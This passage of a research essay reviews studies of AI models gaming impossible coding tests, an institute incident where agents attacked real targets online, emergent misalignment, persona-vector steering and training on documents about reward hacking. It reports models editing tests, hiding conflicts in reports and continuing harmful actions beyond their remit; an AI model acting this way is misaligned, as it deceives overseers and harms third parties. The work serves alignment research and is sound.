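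In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for established programming problems so that at least one test contradicted the written description of what the program should do. They told the models to follow the description and not to change the tests, so a model could pass every test only by breaking an instruction. On 349 problems from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted one another. On 103 self-contained puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more.

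These figures measure what the models did, not what they knew. In one transcript, a model defended its change as a way to keep older software working, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used a similar design and also examined the models' reasoning. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task's description. Five models attempted each task six times, under different levels of pressure and with or without a note that a human auditor would review every change. Ozer and Nti later added two more models. An episode counted as cheating if the model edited the tests or wrote a program that gave the wrong answer the bad test required.

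| Model | Cheating episodes out of 120 | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Final report explained it clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 0 |

In 454 of the 467 cheating episodes (97%), the model's reasoning showed that it had recognised the conflict between the test and the description. In about a third, the model called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. This is good evidence of knowledge at the time of acting, but Ozer and Nti designed this part of the analysis after reading the transcripts. They also used two language models as judges, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, was among the models tested.

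The experiment also compared what the models said they would do with what they did. Each model separately read 200 written dilemmas and chose between an honest option and a shortcut in each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 never chose the shortcut, yet GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of the programming episodes and Kimi K3 in 69%. An engineer who had tested them only on the dilemmas would have expected neither to cheat.

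Some of the episodes may not have been breaches. The instructions told the models to follow the description but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, so a model could have been unsure which took priority. When Ozer and Nti added a passage saying that the description came first and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome, the models did not cheat in any of the 280 episodes. The passage may have settled a real doubt about where the boundary lay, but it also told the models that they could obey without failing, which gave them less reason to break the rule. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, though a model that called its own work cheating was probably not in much doubt.

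If models cheat to avoid the difficulty of succeeding honestly, they should cheat more often as tasks get harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested this with word games and puzzles. They planted opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and automatically recorded whether a model used them. They then made the games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses. Across most of the five models and three games, the share of games in which the model cheated rose at every step. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced the rate in all five models but did not bring it to zero. The models received this ban in their instructions before playing, so any model that cheated under it had already read the rule.

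ImpossibleBench seems to show the opposite, since models cheated more on problems whose original versions were easier. The two results are compatible because difficulty changes the gain from cheating in one setting but not the other. In Roth and colleagues' games, a model with a 90% chance of winning honestly can gain at most 10 percentage points by cheating, while one with a 20% chance could gain 80. On an impossible task, a model that follows the rules always fails, so the gain from cheating is the same however hard the original problem was. Difficulty then mainly affects how easy it is to cheat, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may need longer to understand a complicated project before they can find a shortcut.

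Pressure has a less consistent effect. Roth and colleagues told some models that their existence depended on winning, but this made little difference, and two of the five models cheated less when the stakes were higher. Ozer and Nti found that a threat of shutdown had no effect, while repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86% among the three original models that cheated. These models don't behave as if self-preservation were their main concern, which is some evidence against assuming that instrumental convergence directly describes current systems.

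### Exceeding the scope of a task

The most serious recent cases went beyond puzzles. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been testing models on a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. By the institute's count, quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), an agent acted without authorisation on the live internet in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Of the 19 actions catalogued, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

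Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports on reviews that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. Mythos 5 had targeted a real software project after its first attempts at the exercise failed. When Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point in the transcript, the model began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked whether continuing would cause harm, it often acknowledged the risk and then continued. It gave these answers only when prompted, but it gave them before continuing, so they were not just hindsight.

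It remains somewhat unclear whether the model believed its targets were real. Kumari also reports that its reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. A sincere belief in the simulation would make the original breach closer to an accident, but it is a weaker excuse for what the model did after the edits.

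Anthropic added that its models had never stopped trying to solve the exercises they were given. That makes their conduct less sinister, but it is also what we would expect if the objection is right, because the ordinary goal of solving a security exercise was enough to give them a motive to breach.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents working inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. This is a risk assessment, not a record of a breach, but it considers ability and motive together, while the dual-use argument treats them separately.

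When a rule hinders a system's goal, the system has something to gain by breaking it, but models differ widely in how often they do so. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which rates of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the two Claude models faced the same impossible tests as the others, never cheated, and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 episodes.

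### Reducing the pull

Designers can refuse to trade a rule against the goal at all. A planner that rejects overlong routes before it considers parcels will behave the same in December as in June. This fully removes the worry about the size of the penalty for breaches that the predictor recognises. It doesn't help with missed breaches or with permitted actions that defeat the rule's purpose, and a higher shadow price makes both more attractive. A safety margin can catch some of the missed breaches. Rejecting any route predicted to take more than eight and a half hours would catch every overlong route that the predictor underestimated by less than thirty minutes. In June, this margin would reduce deliveries by about 3 parcels a day.

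Another response is to make the agent try less hard to find the best option. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design in *Quantilizers* (2016). Instead of taking the top-scoring action, the agent picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions it might have taken anyway. For the planner, that means choosing among the best 96 of the 962 routes that pass the filter. Even if both missed breaches are among them, it will pick one on about 2% of mornings instead of every morning. In general, this method makes any given action at most ten times as likely as it was under random choice. That limit may not be enough if breaches are catastrophic. If random choice would lead to a breach once in a million choices, the agent could commit one as often as once in a hundred thousand, which may still be too many.

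The planner could also aim for a fixed target. If it needs only 130 parcels in June, a driver can deliver them in about eight and a quarter hours, so the nine-hour rule doesn't stop the planner from meeting its target. But if a manager raised the target to 140, the deliveries would take ten hours, and the planner would again have a motive to break the rule.

Restrictions that interfere little with the agent's goal may be the most practical answer, because they leave the agent with less to gain from a breach. The company could pay a second driver to deliver whatever the first cannot finish, and give the planner full credit for those parcels. Zhong and colleagues tested a similar idea in ImpossibleBench by letting models stop and flag a faulty task for a human. Cheating on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. The option had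 much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so an easy way to obey doesn't work equally well on every system.

When a rule blocks a goal, there isn't always another way to reach it. People only bother to forbid things that someone would gain by doing, and the most important rules tend to make those who follow them give up a lot. If a driver has to stop after nine hours, a second driver can deliver the remaining parcels. There may be no such substitute when people want to stop an agent from completing its task at all.

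## How small a change turns avoidance into pursuit

A small error can give an agent a motive to break a rule that it previously had no motive to break. Suppose the delivery planner's rounds are so short that the nine-hour limit never reduces the number of parcels it delivers. It scores each route by the parcels delivered, minus 20 if the route is overlong, and picks the route with the highest score. If a programmer then flips a sign by mistake, the planner picks the route with the lowest score instead. It now favors routes with few parcels, and between two routes with equally few, it picks the overlong one because the 20-point penalty now acts as a reward.

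The planner already had information about which routes were overlong, so the mistake did not have to supply it. If a planner discarded overlong routes before scoring the rest, the same flip would make it send out the emptiest allowed route. That would be ruinous for the company but would not break the rule.

A second objection to the reply that knowledge is harmless without motive is that an error can supply the motive. The damage is worse if the agent's goal describes exactly what to avoid.

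### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky applies this worry to a very powerful AI. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk of something worse than an AI quickly killing everyone. Let V be a function that correctly scores every possible outcome by how good it is for people. A system that maximises V differs very little in design from one that maximises −V, so giving the AI this seemingly ideal goal puts it close to a design that would bring about whatever people would find most terrible. Extortion could lead to the same outcome without any error in the code. If the AI gives in to threats, its goal determines the most effective threat, which is to bring about the outcome that V ranks lowest.

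One seemingly easy repair is to add a decoy, a second term, W, that treats some harmless object as the worst thing in the universe. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a certain long number written on it. Suppose a given amount of resources could either lower V by 1 or make enough of this paper to lower W by 1,000. A flipped system, trying to make V + W as low as possible, would spend everything on paper. An extortionist would likewise threaten to make paper.

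However, a system that is still working properly has reason to delete the decoy, W. The system scores a universe full of this paper as a disaster, and the only likely cause is the presence of W in its goal. It would therefore leave W out of any successor it built, and the successor would have V without protection. Yudkowsky considers a further repair, in which W names some unimportant event that would happen occasionally anyway, so that deleting W would not prevent it. Designers would then have to weight W so that the system put a little of its effort, but not all of it, into preventing the event.

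Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early system a full description of human values, V, and especially not the part that ranks outcomes worse than death. The system would instead avoid large effects on the world unless its operators had approved them. If it learned from examples, the people labelling them would put the same "bad" label on death and on everything worse. If an error then flipped the system's goal, it would seek outcomes labelled "bad" but could not pick out the worst of them. Yudkowsky allows that some subtler error might still recover V.

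He also limits the argument to fates worse than death. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close in design to one that gets −34, but people don't worry much about that and just try to prevent the error. He thinks this is plausibly the best anyone can do about ordinary catastrophes, because an AI powerful enough to save the world will always be a short step from one that could destroy it. He treats fates worse than death differently because they are so bad that even a tiny probability matters, and because few goals would lead to them. Most simple goals, taken to an extreme, would kill everyone instead. A system would have to single out the worst outcomes to produce them, so designers can stay far from such a system by leaving out any description of those outcomes.

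Even a small change to a program can be unlikely to happen by chance. If one of a program's ten million bits sets the sign of its goal, a random single-bit error has a one in ten million chance of flipping that bit. Sign flips deserve attention mainly because programmers make them by accident.

Using one label also has a drawback, which a reader pointed out in a comment on Arbital. If the system has to choose between a catastrophe and something worse, it will rank them equally. Suppose the chance of a sign flip is one in a million, and the chance of a forced choice like this is one in a hundred thousand. A system with separate labels brings about the worse outcome only if its sign flips, so the risk is one in a million. A system with a single label picks the worse outcome in half of the forced choices, so the risk is five in a million. On these numbers, the single label does more harm than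 good. Yudkowsky could answer that a flipped system would devote all its resources to the worst outcome, while a bad choice between two evils might do much less damage. That is plausible, but the case for the single label then depends on how much less damage the bad choice would do.

Another reader doubted that designers could withhold the information. To learn that people value freedom from pain, a system has to compare it with being in pain, so it seems bound to learn what people dislike as well as what they like.

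### A reversed reward at OpenAI

An accident at OpenAI supports that second reader. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. Raters picked the best of four continuations. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly.

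Left to itself, this kind of practice tends to end in incoherent text that happens to score well. To prevent that, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the way the original model wrote. In simplified form, the language model was trying to maximise

R = r − βd,

where r is the reward model's score, d measures the drift and β sets how much the drift matters.

A rewrite of the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. This makes sense if the first flip reversed the whole of R, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty's original sign. Invented numbers, with β set to 1, illustrate the effect.

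| Continuation | r | d | Correct: r − d | Everything reversed: −r + d | Penalty reversed again: −r − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Obscene and fluent | −3 | 2 | −5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gibberish | −2 | 30 | −32 | 32 | −28 |

With everything reversed, the model scores best by writing gibberish, because it is rewarded for drifting. Restoring the penalty makes gibberish score poorly again, so the model does best with fluent text that raters would hate. The instructions had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. The team was asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

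The reward model had learned what raters disliked so that it could steer the language model away from it, and the bug used the same knowledge to steer the language model towards it. The drug-design team that inverted its toxicity score did the same thing on purpose. Although the raters had only chosen the best of four continuations, the reward model learned enough about bad ones to lead the language model to them. If the instructions had ranked explicit text no lower than gloomy text, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's single label, the reversed reward would have pushed the language model less strongly towards explicit text.

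However, the accident happened during training. The knowledge was in the reward model, and the language model became obscene only through training on the reversed score. A finished language model has no single number that sets the sign of its goal, so it is much less clear what a small error in the model would do.

### The Waluigi effect

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, conjectured that finished language models have a similar weakness, in that training a model to have some property, such as politeness, makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart to the Nintendo hero Luigi.

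One of Nardo's arguments is a version of the description-length argument. Specifying a character such as a polite, honest assistant takes a lot of information because concepts like honesty are complicated, but reversing its traits takes very little more. If ten traits take 10,000 bits to describe, reversing all of them might add only ten bits. Nardo's other arguments concern the texts that models learn from. Stories with heroes usually have villains, and if an online forum bans a topic, people there probably keep bringing it up. On these arguments, a model might produce a breach after seeing a rule because the two often occur together in its training data, even if it doesn't know exactly where the boundary lies.

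Nardo also conjectured that a chatbot tends to fall into the bad character and stay there, because a villain can pretend to be polite but a polite character would never be rude. Commenters on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* tested this with a toy example. Suppose the good character always writes "A", the bad one writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and each character is equally likely at the start. Each "A" makes the bad character less likely, and after ten its probability is 1 in 1,025. Measured from the start, the chance of ever seeing a "B" is one half, however long the conversation runs. But if the model's context holds only the last ten letters, the bad character's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025. Each new letter then has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being "B", so one will appear eventually. Nardo accepted that the change to the bad character was not inevitable.

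The main claim has little direct evidence. One commenter thought it rested largely on the bad behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which poor training might explain, and pointed out that fine-tuning seemed to have made ChatGPT harder to manipulate. Another proposed a fair test, which was to check whether trained chatbots misbehave in this way more than raw language models do. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* adds that many traits have no exact opposite. For example, the opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist. It also argues that training a model to be kind should not make unkindness easier to elicit, because the model had already learned both concepts from human writing. If so, the main claim applies only to characters that developers had to work to create.

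### Insecure code and general malice

Researchers have much better evidence for an effect called emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code that the user hadn't asked for, without any warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

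*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model in the original experiment gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the original team had fixed in advance. The second figure better indicates how common the behaviour was. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and the effect largely disappeared when the team used almost the same insecure code but had the user request it for a security course. The misalignment apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

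This could be a sign flip, in which the insecure code reversed everything safety training had taught the model about what a good assistant avoids. The model had also read an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by or about bad people, so it might instead have treated the insecure code as evidence that it was now playing one of them. In both cases the model drew on knowledge it already had, but only in the first did that knowledge come from lessons about what to avoid.

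In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. If the malice came from reversing safety lessons, this version should have become less misaligned than the ordinary one, because it had much less to reverse. It became about as misaligned. When they trained a different model by trial and error with rewards instead of worked examples, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the version with it. This is fairly strong evidence against the sign-flip account.

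Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that models that behaved better at the start got worse by a larger amount, which seems to favour the dual-use argument. They suggest that the training erodes existing alignment. But a model that starts near the top of a ten-point scale also has more room to fall, and they warn that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

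They also found that the effect appeared in GPT-4o but, when they repeated the training, appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores in all four model families it covers. The two findings are reasonably consistent, because the two open models in that study also had more than 200 billion parameters.

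### Directions that detect a trait and also produce it

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers can use these to build persona vectors. They start with a description of a trait, such as malice, and collect examples in which the model shows the trait and others in which it doesn't. They average the activations in each group and subtract the second average from the first to get a vector, v. To monitor the trait, they measure how far the model's activations h extend in the direction of v. To change it, they replace h with h + αv, which suppresses the trait if α is negative and strengthens it if α is positive.

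With persona vectors, avoidance and pursuit differ only in the sign of the coefficient α, so anyone who can use the vector v to suppress malice can also use it to produce malice. But the researchers choose α, just as the experimenters supplied the motive in Vanderelst and Winfield's robot game. A model can contain a direction for malice without having any reason to move along it.

Wang and colleagues found similar directions by comparing GPT-4o before and after it became misaligned. They used a program that breaks activations into about two million features, and identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed malicious behavior in the misaligned versions. Another of the ten is active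 on sarcastic accounts of what not to do. This feature is, in a sense, knowledge of what to avoid, but the model seems to have learned it from ordinary text rather than from safety training.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful training begins. The test compared a 14-billion-parameter model's activations for the same answer under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences defined a small set of directions. Adding these directions to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Blocking them throughout training on bad advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were similarly able to predict a model's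 alignment scores after narrow training from its activations before that training.

Nadaf's results come from one model that had already been through instruction training, so they can't show where the directions came from. Blocking those directions also removed the bad advice that the training was meant to teach, so it may have removed the model's ability to play a bad character. The security-course control also worked poorly in that model, since the versions trained on the educational version of the code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on insecure code.

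There may not be a single direction for malice either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code increased the misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. Nadaf also describes work by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the bad persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt think training compensated for the steering. They ran each version only once, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that reversing a sign in a neural network doesn't always reverse the behaviour.

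*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a rank-1 adapter, the simplest add-on of its kind, is enough to cause emergent misalignment. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, such an adapter needs only 10,000 numbers of its own, in a model that may have billions. However, those numbers have to be the right ones, and developers find them by training on harmful examples. Nadaf's random directions had no such effect. So a model can be a small change away from malice and still be unlikely to become malicious by accident.

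### Noticing the change and undoing it

A complete sign flip should be easy to notice. Before training starts, engineers could test the reward on a dozen pairs of texts in which one is clearly better. If it favours the worse text in nearly every pair, its sign is probably reversed. They would have to test the final signal the language model receives, since the error could lie in the code that combines the parts. Ziegler and colleagues suggest copying Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. A rater who kept seeing obscene text could then have halted the training while the team slept.

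Emergent misalignment can also sometimes be caught early. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and their tests still found no misaligned answers. This warning sign is only available if the model represents the trait, which is in some tension with Yudkowsky's advice to leave out descriptions of the worst outcomes. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appears late, after the model has nearly mastered its task. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping earlier would have kept at least 90% of the task performance with no measurable misalignment.

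The change appears easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues trained the model that had learned to write insecure code on correct examples, about 200 were enough to suppress the misalignment. Even training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, nearly removed it.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks. Mixing good and bad data from the start had the same result. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o almost never gave a misaligned answer to an ordinary question, but did so 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answer as Python code. Similarly, GPT-4.1 models trained on the security-course control looked safe until a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.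 Wang and colleagues retrained partly on secure code, which may undo more of the damage than general conversation does, but a clean score on ordinary questions would not show whether it had.

Stopping training early may have the same weakness. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of their early-stopped models did about as badly as the fully trained version.

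All these remedies also assume that people can stop the system and retrain it. People could do that with GPT-2 and with the models in these experiments. The agent Yudkowsky has in mind is powerful enough to prevent them from doing so, and after a sign flip it would have the usual instrumental reasons to prevent them.

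## Whether learning about breaches changes what an agent wants

Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code changed its conduct in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Lessons about a boundary might likewise change more than an agent's knowledge. Both the dual-use argument and the usual reply rest on the independence assumption, which is that giving an agent more information about a boundary doesn't change its inclination to cross it. The two planners, for example, had the same table and differed only in what they wanted.

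"Inclination" here means how likely the agent is to choose a breach when it already understands the consequences. The term needs defining because information can change what an agent does without changing its inclination. When the hungry man learned that the larder key was under the doormat, he wanted to lift the doormat, though he was no hungrier than before.

The assumption is true of the delivery planner by construction. Its table and scoring rule are in separate files, so a programmer can correct the table without changing the penalty for a long day. For other agents the assumption could be false, because learning about breaches could make an agent more or less inclined to commit them. If it made the agent more inclined, teaching it the boundary would supply the motive that premise 4 requires, and the danger conclusion would be much easier to defend. If it made the agent less inclined,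 the same lesson would prevent accidental breaches and also make deliberate ones less likely.

### Paul and the commandment

In his letter to the Romans, the apostle Paul describes how learning a prohibition gave him new knowledge and also changed his desires for the worse. In the translation on Biblia's *Romans 7:7–15*, he writes that he would not have known what it is to covet if the law had not forbidden it. He adds that sin then used the commandment as its opportunity and "produced in me all kinds of covetousness".

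Paul calls the commandment holy, righteous and good, and doesn't blame it for sin. TIPs' *Translation commentary on Romans 7:8* points out that he keeps law and sin distinct, and that the word for "opportunity" originally meant a military base of operations. On his account, sin was already present but "dead", and the commandment gave it somewhere to attack from. Although knowledge did not create the motive out of nothing, the independence assumption still fails, because after hearing the rule the man wants things he didn't want before.

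The commandment against coveting is unusual because it forbids a desire, so anyone in whom it stirs that desire has already broken it. A man who suddenly longed to work ten hours would not yet have broken the nine-hour rule. It is also uncertain whose experience the passage describes. A note to NET Bible's *Romans 7:7–8* describes an enormous debate over whom Paul means by "I", and one candidate is Paul himself before his conversion.

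### The white bear

Psychologists have tested a related idea, that trying to keep a thought out of mind brings it back. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues had 34 students sit alone and speak their thoughts into a tape recorder. Half spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, then five minutes trying to think of it. During the first task, they rang a bell whenever they mentioned the bear or it came to mind. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order.

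The students thought of the bear more than once a minute on average while trying not to. When they tried to think of it, those who had suppressed the thought first had it 22.06 times on average, compared with 16.38 times for those who had started with this task. The students who had suppressed it first also rang the bell more often as the five minutes went on, whereas the ringing declined in every other period.

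Wegner and colleagues suggested that someone trying not to think of the bear thinks instead of the light switch, the door and other things nearby. They come to associate each of these with the bear, so the room is later full of reminders. A single distraction should leave fewer reminders, so in a second experiment the researchers told one group to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. These students found the bear no easier to suppress, but the later rebound disappeared.

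Wegner later proposed the theory of ironic processes, which *No sound is more distracting than the one you're trying not to* summarises. One mental process searches for other things to think about, and a second checks whether the unwanted thought has returned. To do this, the second process must include the thought it is checking for. The search takes effort and stops when the person gives up or gets too busy, but the checking takes almost no effort and continues, which keeps the unwanted thought easy to bring to mind. The checking process is rather like a violation predictor that a person applies to her own mind, and Minsky's person who leaves a room without considering the window would not need it.

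The evidence for the rebound is weak. In *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025), Niczyporuk reviews three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, and all three found a small to medium effect. One of them, also called *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found that the size of the effect depended on the thought and on how the experimenters counted it. In the most recent, by Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2019), the effect was in the opposite direction in 46% of cases, and the rebound was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. People usually do think less about the target while suppressing it, except perhaps when another task takes up their attention.

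Experiments with a different design suggest the opposite. Participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try to keep the second out of mind. In a surprise test, they remember the suppressed words less well than words that nobody prompted them to recall or suppress, and Niczyporuk reports that this result replicates well. *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* describes people who practised not imagining some of their fears. Three months later, those fears were less vivid, which is evidence against a rebound. But fears they had not practised on had faded about as much, so the result doesn't show a lasting benefit.

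Even a reliable rebound would give Paul little support. Both groups of students had the same information about the bear, so the difference between them came from the effort of suppression, not from anything they had learned. The experiment also measured how often they thought of the bear, not whether they wanted it. Reactance, the tendency to want something more because it is forbidden, is closer to what Paul describes. Wegner and colleagues doubted that reactance explained their results, because it should also have led students ordered to think of the bear to avoid the thought afterwards, and it did not. *Taming the white bear* nevertheless reports that suppression works better when people feel less reactance, so reactance may explain some of the initial failures to suppress the thought.

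### Facts and conduct in the same parameters

The assumption is more doubtful for language models. Unlike the planner, a language model has no separate file for its motives. The same parameters store facts and produce everything the model does. The model learns from a passage of text by predicting it, and the training program then shifts those parameters slightly to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was.

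Let q be the probability that the model would commit a breach in some particular situation. A training step of size η changes q by approximately

Δq ≈ −η ∇q · ∇L,

where ∇q and ∇L are lists of how q and L respond to each parameter. The product is zero if the changes that make the passage easier to predict have, on balance, no effect on the breach. The independence assumption requires it to be zero, or to cancel out over many steps, for every passage that conveys information about the boundary. Nothing in the training procedure ensures this. The product may still be tiny, because two unrelated directions among billions of parameters are usually almost at right angles. How badly the assumption fails is therefore a matter for experiment.

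Some passages in a model's training text are more likely than others to affect its conduct. A model could store "Claude cheats on tests whenever it can" as a fact about the world, like the capital of Peru. But when developers later ask the model to answer as Claude, it has to predict what Claude would write, and the statement is directly relevant to that prediction. Researchers use the term out-of-context learning for cases where a model applies a statement from its training in a conversation where nobody has mentioned it.

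### Documents about cheating

In 2025, an Anthropic team (Hu, Wright and colleagues) tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated two large collections of articles about an imaginary world. In one, Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance, and in the other it never does. Both collections discuss reward hacking at length and use the relevant words about equally often, but neither contains an example of a model doing it. The team trained several models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks that gave them some temptation to cut corners.

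The largest model reward hacked in 4.7% of responses before this training, 9.1% after reading about a Claude that always cheats, and 3.5% after reading about one that never does. For a version of Claude Haiku, the figures were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Two of the smaller models did not fit this pattern. One did not cheat more after the "always" collection, and the "never" collection did not reduce cheating in the other, which often failed to stay on task.

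These results count against the simplest version of the worry, that a model which reads a lot about breaches will commit more of them. The "never" collection was full of information about reward hacking, but it reduced reward hacking in most of the models. In an effect reminiscent of the white bear, the share of cases in which the largest model's private reasoning mentioned maximising reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2% after the "never" collection, although the model cheated less. Hu and colleagues think the mentions increased because some of the articles explained that serving the user is the best way to earn reward.

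But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Claude's imagined character. In the "always" collection, Anthropic's training environments are also easy to exploit and cheating is the most efficient way to earn reward, whereas in the other collection the environments are secure and cheating isn't worthwhile. A model could have cheated more because it had learned that cheating works, much as the hungry man learns where the key is.

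Realistic further training removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's work, but some milder ones remained. In another experiment, the models very rarely mentioned reward after further training. The team then rewarded them for cheating, and those trained on the "always" collection resumed reasoning about reward much more often than the others did. Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject than a model would ordinarily be trained on at once.

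### Learning what the grader rewards

A later experiment changed only what models believed about rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on one of two matching sets of documents. In one set, the program that grades the model rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy was then given a programming task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

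A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both versions learned from the same documents, so the wider gap in the later version must come from changes in the model itself. Training with rewards had apparently made it care more about the grader's verdict, and it had learned from the documents how to get a good one.

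Here the information mostly serves a motive the model already had, which the independence assumption allows. But one detail suggests that the assumption doesn't always hold. In the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, even the set in which the grader rewards finishing no matter what. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty and promises made the model more honest overall. If so, both the subject of the documents and the facts in them changed the model's conduct.

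### Stories about well-behaved AI

Both of these teams started with models already trained on most of the internet. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see how stories about AI affect them. They trained one on ordinary text and two others on the same text with about 1% synthetic documents added. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices and behaving either well or badly. The researchers then asked the models to choose, as "an AI assistant", between a good and a bad action in short scenarios. They had written documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held out another 1,503 for comparison.

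| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| With badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| With well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

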